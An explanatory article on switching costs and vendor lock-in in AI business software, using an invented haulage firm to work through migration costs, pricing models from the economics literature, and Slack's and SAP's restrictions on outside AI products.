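# Switching costs and lock-in in AI business software

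## What builds up in AI business software, and why leaving costs money

AI business software is rented software that lets a company's staff, or its other programs, use an AI model on the company's own material. Examples include chat assistants for employees, tools that search internal documents, and tools that read invoices and enter them in the accounts. Suppliers typically charge a fixed monthly price per employee (known as a seat) or charge by the amount of text the model processes. Suppliers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as older software firms that have added AI to the programs their customers already had.

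A company that uses AI business software for a year or two builds up documents, conversations, automated routines and customised assistants in it. To change supplier, it has to move these, rebuild them or give them up. A customer's switching cost is everything it pays, rebuilds or loses by switching, beyond the new supplier's price. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave, so a company that stays because it likes the product is not locked in, however high its switching costs.

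Economists studied switching costs long before AI, using bank accounts, razor blades and mainframe computers as examples. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces these costs to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer must repeat with a new one. Some of that investment is learning and some is paperwork, and AI software involves both. The difference matters, according to Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) research survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, because a customer that has learned two systems can go back to the old one without a new switching cost, whereas a customer that must return rented equipment and rent again faces that cost every time it moves.

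### Two years on one platform

Take an invented company, Tarn Freight, which arranges haulage and has 500 office staff. It has used one supplier's AI platform for two years.

Tarn began by uploading its contracts, customs forms and price lists. These files are easy to move, since Tarn can copy them out and probably still has them elsewhere. But the platform searches an index, a stored copy arranged for searching, rather than the files themselves. To build the index, the platform cut each document into passages and turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers, so a search for "driver arrived late" can find a clause headed "delay in delivery". Another supplier's model would give the same passage different numbers, often in a list of a different length, so exported embeddings are useless to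 Tarn unless it keeps using the old embedding model. Otherwise, the new supplier has to process every document again. Most of that is machine time, but people have to restore the rules on who may see which file and check that searches still find the right clause. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, gives embeddings as an example of the features that tie a customer to one provider, and adds that the customer may never have known the design choices behind them.

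Chat histories are more awkward to move. In the Business version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, each user has a separate history that colleagues do not automatically see, according to OpenAI's *Managing data sharing and privacy in ChatGPT Business*. Whatever Tarn's employees have worked out in conversation would be spread across 500 histories. Employees cannot download their own histories either, because OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* says that Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces have no self-service export and that users there must ask the workspace owner. According to OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to export prompts, uploaded files, outputs and conversation history, depending on the organisation's settings and the law. Even then, the exported file is an archive of old conversations. Universities on the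 Edu version can let members export their histories, but OpenAI's *Exporting data from a ChatGPT Edu workspace* says that a file uploaded to another account becomes reference material in that one conversation.

Besides histories, an assistant builds up memory, the facts and preferences it carries from one conversation to the next. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, distinguish knowledge held in a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from knowledge held in logs, user profiles and databases outside it. A supplier could hand over the logs and profiles as text. But according to Dorri and Zwick, the supplier can reconstruct the shared past far better than the user, who often has no comparable record. The text also doesn't reproduce how the old product decided what to recall and when, so the user would still have to re-teach the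 new product some things. Theoretical models differ on whether suppliers will voluntarily offer portability (the ability to take data, settings or agents elsewhere in a form that works there). A monopolist withholds it in the model of *Beyond Provenance* (2026), while Xie (2026), in *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms*, finds conditions under which a platform profits from granting it.

Workflows also build up. When a customer emails Tarn about a missing pallet, the platform reads the message, looks up the shipment in Tarn's tracking program and drafts a reply. It reaches the tracking program through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program read from or act in another. Tarn can write down the workflow's steps and give them to anyone. It cannot carry over the passwords and access rules behind each connection, and its security staff would not want it to, so they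 have to issue and review new ones. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) ranks this set-up work high among AI switching costs, together with prompt libraries and test suites fitted to one model's behaviour. Many such connections now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to tools and data, so a new supplier does not have to rewrite each connector. Xie cautions that a shared protocol only makes a request readable in another system. It does not provide the user's permission to move stored memory or show that the new arrangement works as well as the old one.

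Tarn has also paid for fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a customer's own examples, in this case 8,000 past freight quotes. Tarn owns the examples and can easily reuse them elsewhere, but customers usually can't take the tuned weights with them. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, so suppliers of closed models keep them. If Tarn had tuned an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the weights, it could have taken the result with it. Instead, it tunes a second model from scratch and tests it.

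Agents are the last of the technical assets. An agent is an AI model given instructions, tools and data so that it can carry out tasks in several steps. Tarn's agents are harder to move than their instructions, which are ordinary text and take minutes to copy. In IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*, Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester explains that two models, even from the same supplier, may respond differently to the same instructions. An agent that sets prices might cut one so far that a company sells 10,000 items at a loss before anybody notices, so the company has to test its agents on the new model. The sales-software firm 6sense told IT Brew that its bank of test cases makes a change of model a routine check. It also tries to minimize the parts it finds hardest to move: tuned models, embeddings and their indexes, instructions adjusted to one model's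 quirks, and the record of past evaluations. Most companies seem to be less prepared. Kjell Carlsson of Gartner, another research firm, said customers are often unsure even what they would need to migrate.

*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Among those whose company had replaced the model inside a working application in the previous year, 70% said the change took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond the swap itself, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% described it as close to a change of settings. These companies kept the rest of the application, so the figures leave out the work of moving indexes and histories and of retraining. They also leave out companies that were too daunted to switch. Both omissions suggest that a full move costs more.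 But a few weeks of one engineer's time is a small expense for a large company, and the survey answers do not show how many engineers worked on each swap.

The rest is staff knowledge and routines, which can't be exported. Tarn's staff know which jobs the assistant does well and how to phrase a request, and managers have arranged the day around it. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes the same process in software teams: once they have fitted their tests, tools and skills to one AI platform, the company depends on the supplier for the way it makes software as well as for the systems it runs.

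Tarn's switching costs depend largely on what sort of product it bought. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a company which writes its own programs and rents only the model has fairly low switching costs, because several suppliers offer comparable models and the code stays portable. It expects AI features in ready-made business applications to deepen the lock-in those applications already had, through proprietary data formats and staff training. Tarn bought a finished platform, so it is closer to the second situation. AI may also reduce some of the costs of switching. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that agents will take over most of the mapping and testing in a migration, and that the remaining lock-in will come from context a customer cannot export or business partners who refuse to move.

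### When a move pays

Tarn should switch only if the present value of what it gains exceeds its switching cost, S. Present value is the worth today of money that arrives later. S consists of rebuilding, retraining, running two systems at once, and the risk of disruption. It excludes what Tarn spent on its present set-up over the past two years, because that money is gone whether Tarn stays or leaves. Of that earlier work, only the part Tarn would have to repeat counts towards S.

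These figures are illustrative. Rebuilding takes 700 hours of engineers' time at $100 an hour, or $70,000. Retraining 500 people for two hours each at $50 an hour costs $50,000. For two months Tarn runs both systems and pays the rival's price of $40 a seat on top of its old bill, which adds $40,000. Tarn also estimates a one-in-ten chance of a botched changeover, which would cost $200,000 in late or wrong quotes, so it adds an expected cost of $20,000. The total, S, is $180,000.

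Suppose the rival's product is equally good and Tarn plans 36 months ahead. Five hundred seats over 36 months make 18,000 seat-months, so S comes to $180,000 / 18,000 = $10 per seat-month. The present supplier can therefore charge up to $50 a seat each month, $10 more than the rival, before Tarn would save money by leaving.

In general, with N seats, T months, a gain of g per seat per month and a monthly discount rate r, switching pays if

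N × g × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r > S

and when r is zero the left side is simply N × g × T. A discount rate of 1% a month lifts Tarn's threshold from $10 to about $12, because Tarn pays S at once and collects the savings slowly. The planning horizon matters much more. A company that expects the whole market to look different in a year, and so counts only 12 months of savings, would put up with a premium of $30. Quality enters on the same footing as price. If the rival's product were worth $4 more per seat per month to Tarn, the present supplier's room would shrink to $6.

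The $10 is a ceiling because the supplier does not know S and loses the account if it guesses too high. Farrell and Klemperer discuss models in which customers' switching costs differ and suppliers cannot tell the customers apart. Suppliers in these models charge existing customers more than newcomers, and customers with low switching costs leave. A customer can also lower its own S in advance. If Tarn gives 100 of its staff the rival's product now, it will have done some of the learning and connecting before it negotiates, which strengthens its position. Economists call using several competing suppliers at once multi-homing. The chief digital officer of Sanofi, the drug company, told IT Brew that he had instead avoided contracts under which an outside supplier would take in the company's core data, and had built a central data store and an internal assistant with two partner firms. He was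 still working on how to prepare what he called "the disentanglement".

Some companies do switch. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites Lindy, a startup that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to the much cheaper models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The paper also quotes an estimate that moving usage towards open models would be worth around $25 billion a year worldwide, and treats users' failure to do so as a sign of what they will pay for reliability, integration and avoiding migration. Since some of that money would buy a more reliable service, the $25 billion cannot all be counted as the cost of lock-in.

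### Cheap first, expensive later

Suppliers who know that customers will be stuck should be willing to pay to get them. Farrell and Klemperer's core model of this has two identical suppliers, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs a supplier c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Switching suppliers between periods costs the customer s. Nobody discounts the future, the customer values the service enough to buy in both periods, and neither supplier can commit in the first period to a price for the second.

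The reasoning runs backwards. In the second period the rival can go no lower than c₂ without making a loss. The customer would have to pay s on top to reach that offer, so the present supplier charges just under c₂ + s, keeps the customer and makes a profit of s. In the first period both suppliers can see that profit waiting. Each is prepared to lose up to s to win it, and competition drives the first price down to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays

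(c₁ − s) + (c₂ + s) = c₁ + c₂

which is what it would have paid had switching been free. In Tarn's case, if $40 a seat is what it costs to provide the service, the first three-year contract is priced at $30 and the second at $50. Tarn pays $540,000 and then $900,000, a total of $1.44 million, the same as two contracts at $40.

Klemperer calls the two prices the "bargain" and the "rip-off", and argues that in this simple world they cancel out. The low first price is not an attempt to ruin a competitor, and the high second price does not show that the supplier earns excess profit over the life of the account. Nobody ever switches, even though the rival's offer sets the price throughout, so a low switching rate is compatible with fierce competition or with very little. The same applies to the finding repeated in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) that 11% of enterprise teams changed model supplier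 in a year, while 66% upgraded with the one they had.

The first half of the pattern is visible in AI. Carlsson told IT Brew that suppliers usually subsidise use of their AI products so that anyone in a company can afford to start. The second half is harder to confirm because the market is so young.

### Where the sum stops cancelling

The result depends on the discount matching the later overcharge, and there are several ways for it to fall short.

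The switching cost can turn out larger than anyone expected. Suppose that when Tarn signed, both sides thought leaving would cost $60,000, and the supplier discounted by that much. Staff all over the company then built agents, because agents were cheap to build, and the switching cost rose to $180,000. Tarn now faces a $180,000 overcharge after a discount of only $60,000. Carlsson describes this sort of drift, in which departments start things at subsidised prices and the IT department has to maintain them afterwards. In the simplest model, where suppliers are alike, the customer's foresight makes no difference, because suppliers bid away the future profit whether or not the customer anticipates it. When suppliers' costs differ, the later price depends on which one the customer joined, so a buyer that compares only first-year offers can choose badly.

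A supplier can also change the terms after the customer has joined. According to Xie, once outside developers have built agents on an AI platform, the platform can raise its fees, restrict access to data, change its certification rules, send fewer tasks to a developer's agent or favour its own. Xie writes about developers, but most of these changes could also affect a corporate customer that has built agents. A change that makes leaving harder is worse for the customer than an ordinary price rise, because it raises the switching cost, s, after the discount has been settled.

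A contract that fixed everything would stop the supplier from making reasonable changes when computing costs move or a tool turns out to be unsafe. Farrell and Klemperer add that a supplier whose price is fixed can still let quality slide. A contract that covers price but not quality may therefore serve the customer worse than no contract, because it pushes the supplier towards a more wasteful way of taking advantage of the customer. This is a real concern for AI services, where quality includes how fast the model answers and which version is used. Carlsson advises customers to agree exit clauses before signing that cover taking out data, models and agents, but he doubts that many current contracts have them.

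Suppliers may also waste their expected profits on advertising and sales staff instead of offering an early discount, in which case customers pay the later premium without having had the bargain. Even a true discount distorts what people buy. In Klemperer's example, when printers are sold below cost and ink is expensive, people buy too many printers and then print too little. Similarly, if AI agents were subsidised at first and full-price later, customers would take on too many in the first year and be reluctant to run them in the third.

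Switching costs can also keep a customer from moving to a better product. Suppose a newcomer's product is worth $8 more per seat per month to Tarn at the same price. Over 18,000 seat-months that is $144,000, which is less than S, so Tarn stays with its current supplier. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs make it hard for a newcomer to enter on a large scale by winning over other suppliers' customers, and often harder than is good for society. Entering on a small scale is easier when suppliers must charge old and new customers the same price. A supplier with many captive customers then prefers to keep its price high, so newcomers can undercut it for buyers who have not yet chosen. While many companies are still buying their first AI platform, a new supplier can grow without taking customers from its rivals.

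### Do switching costs raise prices overall?

Farrell and Klemperer think that, on balance, switching costs make markets less competitive, though Klemperer concedes that there is little convincing evidence outside the laboratory. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi dispute this view in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2006). They observe that an influential model on the other side, by Beggs and Klemperer, assumes that customers never leave after their first purchase, although some do in real markets.

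Dubé and colleagues model two suppliers that sell somewhat different products over an endless series of periods. The customer is loyal to the supplier it last bought from and gives up something by switching, but its tastes shift at random, so it sometimes switches anyway. Each supplier has a motive to harvest, by charging a loyal customer more, and a motive to invest, by cutting its price today to gain a customer who will probably come back tomorrow. As Dubé and colleagues raised the switching cost in their simulations, the average price paid first fell and then rose. In their basic example, it stayed below its starting level even when the switching cost was high enough to keep the customer loyal 77% of the time.

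With a small switching cost, the customer's current supplier charges a little more, and a rival charges a little less to tempt the customer away. These changes roughly cancel because each supplier still makes a fair share of the sales. But both suppliers now also have a reason to invest in winning customers they can keep, which pulls both prices down. With a large switching cost, the customer nearly always buys from its current supplier at the raised price, so the motive to charge existing customers more outweighs the motive to invest. When Dubé and colleagues made the suppliers ignore the future, the investment motive disappeared and prices only rose. Prices also rose when the products were identical, as in most of the earlier models.

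The three economists used records of household purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine to test which case applied in a real market. They followed the same households over time as prices changed, which let them separate loyalty from taste, and estimated switching costs at 15 to 60% of the purchase price. In their simulations, prices were lower with switching costs at that level than with none. In the final version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, published in 2009, the largest reduction was 18%, and prices did not rise even when the switching cost was about as large as the price of the product.

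Tarn's S of $180,000 is a quarter of the $720,000 it would pay for three years at $40, which falls within the orange juice range. The comparison has limited value because a household buys juice every week or two, while a company renews a software contract every one or three years. A software supplier therefore waits longer for the return on investing in a customer, and a supplier short of cash may not wait that long.

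Evidence from a market closer to business software suggests the opposite. Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied toll-free telephone numbers in the United States, which businesses could not take with them to another phone company until the rules changed. Once they could, AT&T and MCI cut their prices, with the largest cuts on large contracts, where customers had presumably been most locked in. Both findings can be right if leaving a phone company used to mean giving up a number that all of a firm's customers knew, a far larger loss than changing one's brand of juice. For AI software, then, the size of the switching cost matters more than whether one exists. In the model Rhodes (2013) presents in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run, and sometimes leave customers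 better off.

### Obstacles and by-products

Some switching costs arise because the product is useful. Tarn's staff are quick with the assistant because they use it every day, and a model tuned on freight quotes is hard to replace because it is good at them. A supplier could remove these costs only by making the product worse. Suppliers impose other costs deliberately, such as a fee for exporting data or a discount that lapses if the customer buys elsewhere. Klemperer's favourite case is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other firms' blades would not fit.

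The better rival was worth $144,000 more to Tarn, but moving cost $180,000. If the full $180,000 pays for real work, Tarn is right to stay and society loses nothing, since the move would use up more than it gained. If $60,000 of it is instead an export fee, that part is a transfer from Tarn to its old supplier and uses up no resources. The move would then use up $120,000 to gain $144,000, so it would be worth making, but Tarn stays because it would still have to pay the full $180,000.

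Farrell and Klemperer therefore advise regulators to scrutinize firms with market power that choose incompatibility when compatibility would have cost them no more. This test is easy to apply to an export fee but harder to apply to memory, because the feature that saves Tarn's staff from repeating themselves is also the one they would miss most on leaving. Bundles are harder still. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that model suppliers package analytics and developer tools with their models, which may be convenient for customers but also raises switching costs. OpenAI's bar on self-service export in business workspaces is similarly ambiguous. It could be a barrier to leaving, but an employer also has good reason to stop a departing employee from taking two years of company conversations, and the administrator may have a separate way to export them. A company in Tarn's position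 needs to know whether the administrator's export is complete and whether any other product can use it.

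## Slack's 2025 limits on copying messages out

Salesforce owns Slack, a workplace messaging program where employees write to one another in company-wide channels, private channels and direct messages. After a few years, a company's Slack messages contain a good deal of the reasoning behind its decisions, often written down nowhere else. AI search products give better answers when they can use those messages, and until 2025 the vendors of these products could copy the messages through Slack's API and keep the copies.

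After Slack changed its rules on 29 May 2025, outside AI products could do less with what they read in Slack. Companies that had already connected such a product kept all their messages and could go on using both programs.

### The new terms

Since September 2022, Slack's API terms had already barred developers from using the API to compete with Slack, but they contained no mention of bulk export or stored indexes (Slack, 2022). In December 2024, Slack (2024) made explicit its ban on using customers' data to train a large language model (LLM), the type of AI model behind chat assistants.

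The May 2025 terms went much further. They took effect at once for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones, according to Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). Outside applications could no longer export Slack data in bulk, keep lasting copies or indexes of it, or use it in LLMs, according to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025). The LLM ban is narrower than that article suggests, at least in the current terms, dated 10 October 2025. Outside suppliers may not train an LLM on the data, but they may still show a model a few messages to answer an employee's question (Slack, 2025).

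Glean, which sells a tool for searching all of a company's documents, messages and other records, was the best-known supplier affected. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, Glean complained in an email prepared for its customers that the changes were "hampering" their use of their own data with the AI product they had picked. Dust, another AI supplier, suspended the copying of Slack messages for new customers. In *Supporting private channels and direct messages documents from slack*, a thread on the forum of the search company Elastic, a respondent explained that, because of the new terms and limits, Elastic had no plan to extend its Slack connector. Live search was the likely replacement.

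Slack exempted applications that a company builds for its own use, but only if both the app and the product connected to it were made for a single customer. Many suppliers give each customer a template for creating its "own" Slack app, which then sends data to the supplier's product. Slack treats that as commercial distribution, which requires a listing in the Slack Marketplace (its catalogue of reviewed apps) or a separate agreement.

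### Forty-six days for a million messages

Slack also slowed down two API methods that apps use to read conversations. One returns the messages in a channel and the other returns the replies in a thread. Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025) confirms the reported figures: an app sold outside the Marketplace gets at most 15 messages a request and one request a minute. At that speed, a million messages take

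1,000,000 / 15 ≈ 66,667 minutes ≈ 46 days

An app that a customer builds for itself can still read 1,000 messages per request and make at least 50 requests per minute, so it can copy a million messages in about 20 minutes.

The 46-day figure holds only if every request comes back full. Each request covers a single conversation, so a channel with only four messages still takes a minute. The limit works out at 21,600 messages a day, or about 43 for each of the 500 office staff at Tarn Freight, the invented haulage firm. If they wrote more than that, an app relying on these methods would never catch up. Slack can also notify an app of new messages as people post them, up to 30,000 notices an hour according to Slack's *Rate limits*, so the slowdown mainly affects the archive. The ban on bulk export still applies, however fast an app can read messages.

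The limits applied from 29 May 2025 to new apps and to new installations of existing ones. Slack planned to extend them to installations already running on 2 September 2025, then postponed the change to 3 March 2026. It later dropped the plan, and those installations keep their old speed.

That exemption seems to have done little for Glean's customers. Glean's *Slack connector changes* warned them that connectors that only built an index would become unreliable or stop working after 3 March 2026, and that long-term indexing would need a documented exception from Slack. It gave new rate limits on custom apps as one reason, which is hard to reconcile with Slack's account. The terms may explain the difference, since an old installation that can read quickly still has no right to export in bulk.

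### How a stored index answers a question

Suppose someone at Tarn asks an AI search tool why the firm stopped using its Rotterdam depot. The answer is spread across a Slack thread in which a manager complains that "they've lost another six pallets", a spreadsheet of insurance claims, and a letter ending the lease.

A tool with a stored index does most of its work before anyone asks it a question. With an administrator's approval, it connects to Slack, the file store and the email system, copies what it finds and keeps fetching changes. It also copies the access rules, so that a private channel stays private. It then builds the index, which holds each passage's embedding and its words, for exact matches. It also records connections, such as who wrote a spreadsheet, who replies to whom and which project a channel belongs to. Glean calls its version the enterprise graph.

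When the employee asks the question, the tool finds likely passages in every source, removes any the employee isn't allowed to see, and scores the rest on a single scale. It sends only the best few to the language model. The single scale matters because the passages compete for limited space in the model's input. The manager's complaint may be a weak match on its own, but it ranks higher if its author also filed the insurance claims.

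### What changes when the tool may only ask Slack

Since the change, the standard way for outside tools to search Slack messages has been Slack's Real-Time Search API. The tool sends an employee's question to Slack, which searches the messages that employee is allowed to read and returns the matches. Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* forbids developers from storing or copying the results. One supplier, Glean, complies by handling the messages in memory and never writing them to an index, according to its *Slack Real Time Search (RTS)*.

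Live search has advantages over a stored copy. Its results include messages posted a minute ago and follow the current access rules, and there is no second archive for an intruder to steal. A stored copy can be out of date and may, for instance, still show a private channel's messages to an employee who has just left it.

However, the outside tool loses control of the ranking. Slack picks the results, at most 20 to a page, and the tool can only reorder what it receives. If Slack ranks the Rotterdam thread fiftieth, the tool has to request two more pages to find it, and it cannot determine beforehand that the thread is there. Glean can add its own ranking signals but, according to its *Upgrade to Slack RTS*, cannot override what Slack returns.

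Matching by meaning is also less dependable, because Slack offers it only on plans that include its own AI search, and only for queries phrased as questions. Other searches match keywords, so a search for "revenue" does not find a message about "profit". On a cheaper plan, a search for "Rotterdam depot closure" would miss the complaint about six pallets.

Glean still captures some links between people and projects through a second connector, which collects signals of who interacts with whom without storing the messages. Glean uses these signals to improve its ranking. But *Slack hybrid connector best practices* lists multi-step reasoning, such as finding who handled the claims and then what that person wrote about the depot, only for customers with a full index. Glean advises other customers to include channel names, people and dates in their questions, and warns that broad questions may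 be slow or return partial answers.

Speed becomes a serious problem when a question requires counting messages. Slack's *assistant.search.context* method limits each user to 10 requests a minute, apart from short bursts, and each further page of results counts as a request, so a tool can retrieve 200 results a minute. If Tarn's manager asks how many customers complained about late pallets last year, and 4,000 messages match, the tool needs 200 requests and 20 minutes. Slack warns that sustained use at this rate will also hit a daily limit. With a stored index, the tool could go through all 4,000 messages without sending Slack any requests. Most workspaces also have an overall limit that starts at 10 requests a minute, which a few colleagues could use up together. Slack raises this limit to 400 or more for larger teams.

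When Slack refuses a request, Glean's users see an error instead of Slack results, and only Slack can raise the limit. Glean has also dropped its daily digest of Slack activity for customers on live search. Glean has an interest in making the loss look large, and its guides do not measure how often answers are incomplete. But Slack's own documentation confirms the page size, the request limits and the keyword matching, so the difference is real, though its effect on everyday questions is unknown. Live search may work just as well when the answer is in one recent thread.

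### Slack's reasons

In *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025), Slack said it wanted to stop unvetted apps from exporting customers' conversations in bulk. It argued that live search keeps data safer because it doesn't require copying messages or their permissions. A Salesforce spokesperson told Reuters that AI "raises critical considerations around how customer data is handled".

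The worry about unvetted apps explains why Slack makes them read messages more slowly than apps that pass its review, but not why it bans indexes. Glean is now in the Marketplace, so Slack has reviewed it, but it still needs Slack's written permission to keep an index of a customer's messages.

The argument about duplicate copies is stronger, partly because Slack also avoids storing copies of other companies' data in the search tool it sells, which covers their programs as well as Slack. Slack's *How we built enterprise search to be secure and private* explains that the tool queries those programs live and does not store the data in Slack's database. This practice restricts Slack less than Glean, because Slack already holds the Slack messages and needs live queries only for everything else. According to Slack's *Enterprise search*, the tool comes with the Enterprise+ plan, so Slack competes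 with the suppliers whose access it restricts.

Slack allows itself wider use of customer data than it allows outside suppliers. Its supplemental terms dated 27 February 2026 let Salesforce use customer data to train models for services the customer has access to, to improve those services, and to develop products the customer will get at no extra cost (Slack, 2026). The terms had the same clause in April 2024, a year before the API limits (Slack, 2024). Users objected in 2024 to Slack's use of their data in "global" models, which serve all its customers (The Letter Two, *Slack Opens Up Conversational Data to Power Smarter AI Agents*, 2025).

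Slack's *Privacy Principles* narrows the clause considerably. The company promises not to train LLMs or other generative models on customer data. It does train models that recommend channels, suggest emoji and rank search results, and it promises to build the shared ones so that they cannot reproduce a customer's messages. A customer can email Slack to have its data left out.

Slack holds itself to much the same rule on LLM training as it sets for outside suppliers, but it allows itself more freedom to use one customer's data to benefit others. Outside suppliers may not do this directly, whereas Slack's global models learn from many customers and serve them all unless a customer opts out. Slack can rightly say that its customers have already chosen to trust it with their messages and that each extra holder adds risk. But a company that hires Glean has chosen to trust Glean too, and Slack's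 terms do not let the company make that decision alone.

National Law Review reports that many in the industry think Salesforce wants the conversations for its own AI products. The published terms don't establish Salesforce's intent, but they do resemble the avoidable incompatibility that Farrell and Klemperer want regulators to scrutinize. Indexing worked before May 2025 and still works for customers with an exception. Slack could have let any customer's administrator approve a stored index by a reviewed supplier. That would have dealt with unvetted apps without shutting out vetted ones, though the extra copies would still have carried some risk.

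### What a customer can still copy

Slack loosened and clarified the rules in October 2025. It stressed that the restrictions on outside distribution had only ever applied to third-party apps. Wording added to the terms of 10 October lets a supplier cache search results briefly if its app needs them to run, provided the supplier deletes them as soon as that need has passed. Slack also began opening its live search to more outside AI agents that month. In November 2026, Slack's documentation and Glean's described the same arrangement: live queries for outside products, lasting indexes only by exception, and no new reading limits on companies' internal apps.

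A company that wants a full copy can therefore write its own app. Its Slack plan doesn't affect how fast the app can copy messages, because each API method has the same class of rate limit on every plan. The plan does affect live search, which can match by meaning only on Business+ or Enterprise+. Slack has a separate Discovery API for bulk copying, but reserves it for security and compliance work such as legal archives. Glean's older connector for Slack's largest customers used that API until March 2026.

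It is less clear what Tarn may do with its copy. National Law Review warned that firms with internal LLM projects built on Slack archives would have to redesign them. Slack's October clarification contradicts this on storage. But the developer policy that took effect in December 2024 (Slack, 2024) defines an application as any software that uses the API, and forbids developers to train an LLM on the data or share it with third parties "under any circumstances". Read literally, that would stop Tarn from training a model on its own messages, or from copying them with an internal app and giving the file to Glean. Slack's statement that customers building internal apps have "no restrictions on accessing their Slack data" covers access but does not address training or sharing. Tarn would need a written answer from Slack, or perhaps a legal right to export like the one in the European Union's Data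 Act.

The internal route also depends on Slack's software working as intended. On 26 September 2025, a faulty update applied rate limits to customers' own apps for a little over three hours, according to Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025). The harm was probably small, but a company that had built its own search on this access could only wait for the repair.

Slack's May 2025 change made it harder for customers to stay on Slack and use another company's AI. SAP's customers found themselves in the same position after SAP wrote rules for outside AI agents in 2026. Leaving Slack did not become much harder, since a customer's own app can still read the whole archive. Suppose an outside search tool and Slack's own search cost the same, and Tarn values the outside tool at $12 per seat per month with a full index and Slack's search at $9. Tarn buys the outside tool. If live-only access cuts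 that tool's value to $8, Tarn buys Slack's search instead, even though Slack's search has not improved and neither price has changed.

Tarn could get the full index back by moving its messaging to a program that allows one. The advantage of $3 per seat per month comes to $54,000 for 500 seats over 36 months. If the move cost more than that, it would not be worth making, and Tarn would stay with Slack's search because Slack's messaging program is expensive to leave. Under Slack's terms, Tarn would own all its messages but could not use them fully in the product it prefers.

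## SAP's 2026 rules on outside AI agents

SAP, a German software company, sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which many large firms use to keep track of their orders, accounts and stock. All departments work from one set of records, so a salesperson's order reaches the warehouse and the accounts office without anyone retyping it. In April 2026, eleven months after Slack limited what outside AI products could copy, SAP restricted what other companies' AI agents may do in its systems. Control over access matters more in SAP than in Slack, because an agent in SAP might place an order or start a payment, while an AI search tool in Slack mostly reads data.

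### Records and the rules behind them

Suppose Tarn Freight runs its orders and accounts on SAP, and a salesperson asks an AI agent whether a customer may book another $5,000 of haulage on credit. The customer owes $12,000 and has a credit limit of $15,000, so the agent answers no. But $3,000 of the debt is in dispute, and Tarn doesn't count disputed invoices against the limit. The correct total is $9,000 + $5,000 = $14,000, so the booking should go ahead. The agent reads every record correctly but gives the wrong answer because it lacks Tarn's rule on disputed invoices.

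SAP gives a simpler example in a sponsored article on the news site VentureBeat. The net value on a sales order means nothing without the order's currency, and the order starts a chain that runs through delivery and billing to the ledger. These definitions, links and procedures are the system's business logic. An agent needs this logic even more when it writes to the system. Recording a delivery changes the stock and later the bill, so an agent that makes the right calls in the wrong sequence could charge a customer for goods still in the warehouse.

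### What SAP prohibits

In its API policy, SAP (2026) distinguishes published APIs, which it lists in an online catalogue or identifies in a product's documentation, from all others. Customers may use a published API for its documented purpose, such as linking SAP to another program. They may use other APIs only with permission from SAP or its documentation. SAP gives the example of an interface that a customer has programmed for itself, on its own servers or in a private cloud.

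SAP places two large restrictions even on its published APIs. Except through architectures and services that SAP endorses for the purpose, nobody may use them for "systematic and/or large-scale data extraction or replication", or to connect generative or semi-autonomous AI that plans, selects or executes a series of API calls. The AI clause covers an agent that decides for itself to look up the customer, then the invoices, then the disputes, even if it makes only three calls and changes nothing. It does not cover a conventional program that sends each new invoice to Tarn's bank in a fixed sequence.

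The policy allows SAP to monitor API use and to slow, suspend or end a customer's access. Customers are not allowed to bypass the limits with proxies, gateways or their own code. Any legal duty SAP has to let customers export data still applies, including when they switch suppliers.

SAP's rules give no figure for "large-scale". Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) criticized this omission in May. Unlike Slack's customers, SAP's customers have an exact limit only where a product's documentation sets a quota.

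SAP's explanations since then have been milder than the policy. The policy forbids customers to use unpublished interfaces, whereas SAP's slides for customers describe them as unsupported and used at the customer's own risk. In the slides, SAP also promises to talk to customers before imposing any restriction. When a participant at a webinar on 30 June pointed out the difference in tone between the policy and SAP's list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), SAP replied that the policy sets the legal framework and the FAQ explains how customers can work within it, according to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), published by ASUG, the user group for SAP customers in the Americas. In a dispute, a customer might have to rely on the FAQ, which SAP (2026) says it may update from time to time. SAP does not appear to have issued a later version of the policy.

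### One request through the endorsed route

If Tarn's credit agent runs on Microsoft's Copilot, the route SAP prefers uses Agent2Agent (A2A), the open standard by which agents from different suppliers exchange tasks. Tarn's agent sends the salesperson's question as a task through SAP's Agent Gateway to an agent in Joule, SAP's own AI assistant. The Joule agent works out which records it needs, makes the API calls and returns an answer, which Tarn's agent passes on to the salesperson.

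Tarn pays Microsoft for its agent and controls the requests the agent sends and how it uses the answers. SAP owns everything in between and can meter it. Even if Copilot were better than Joule at sorting out disputed invoices, Tarn would benefit little, because Joule does that work.

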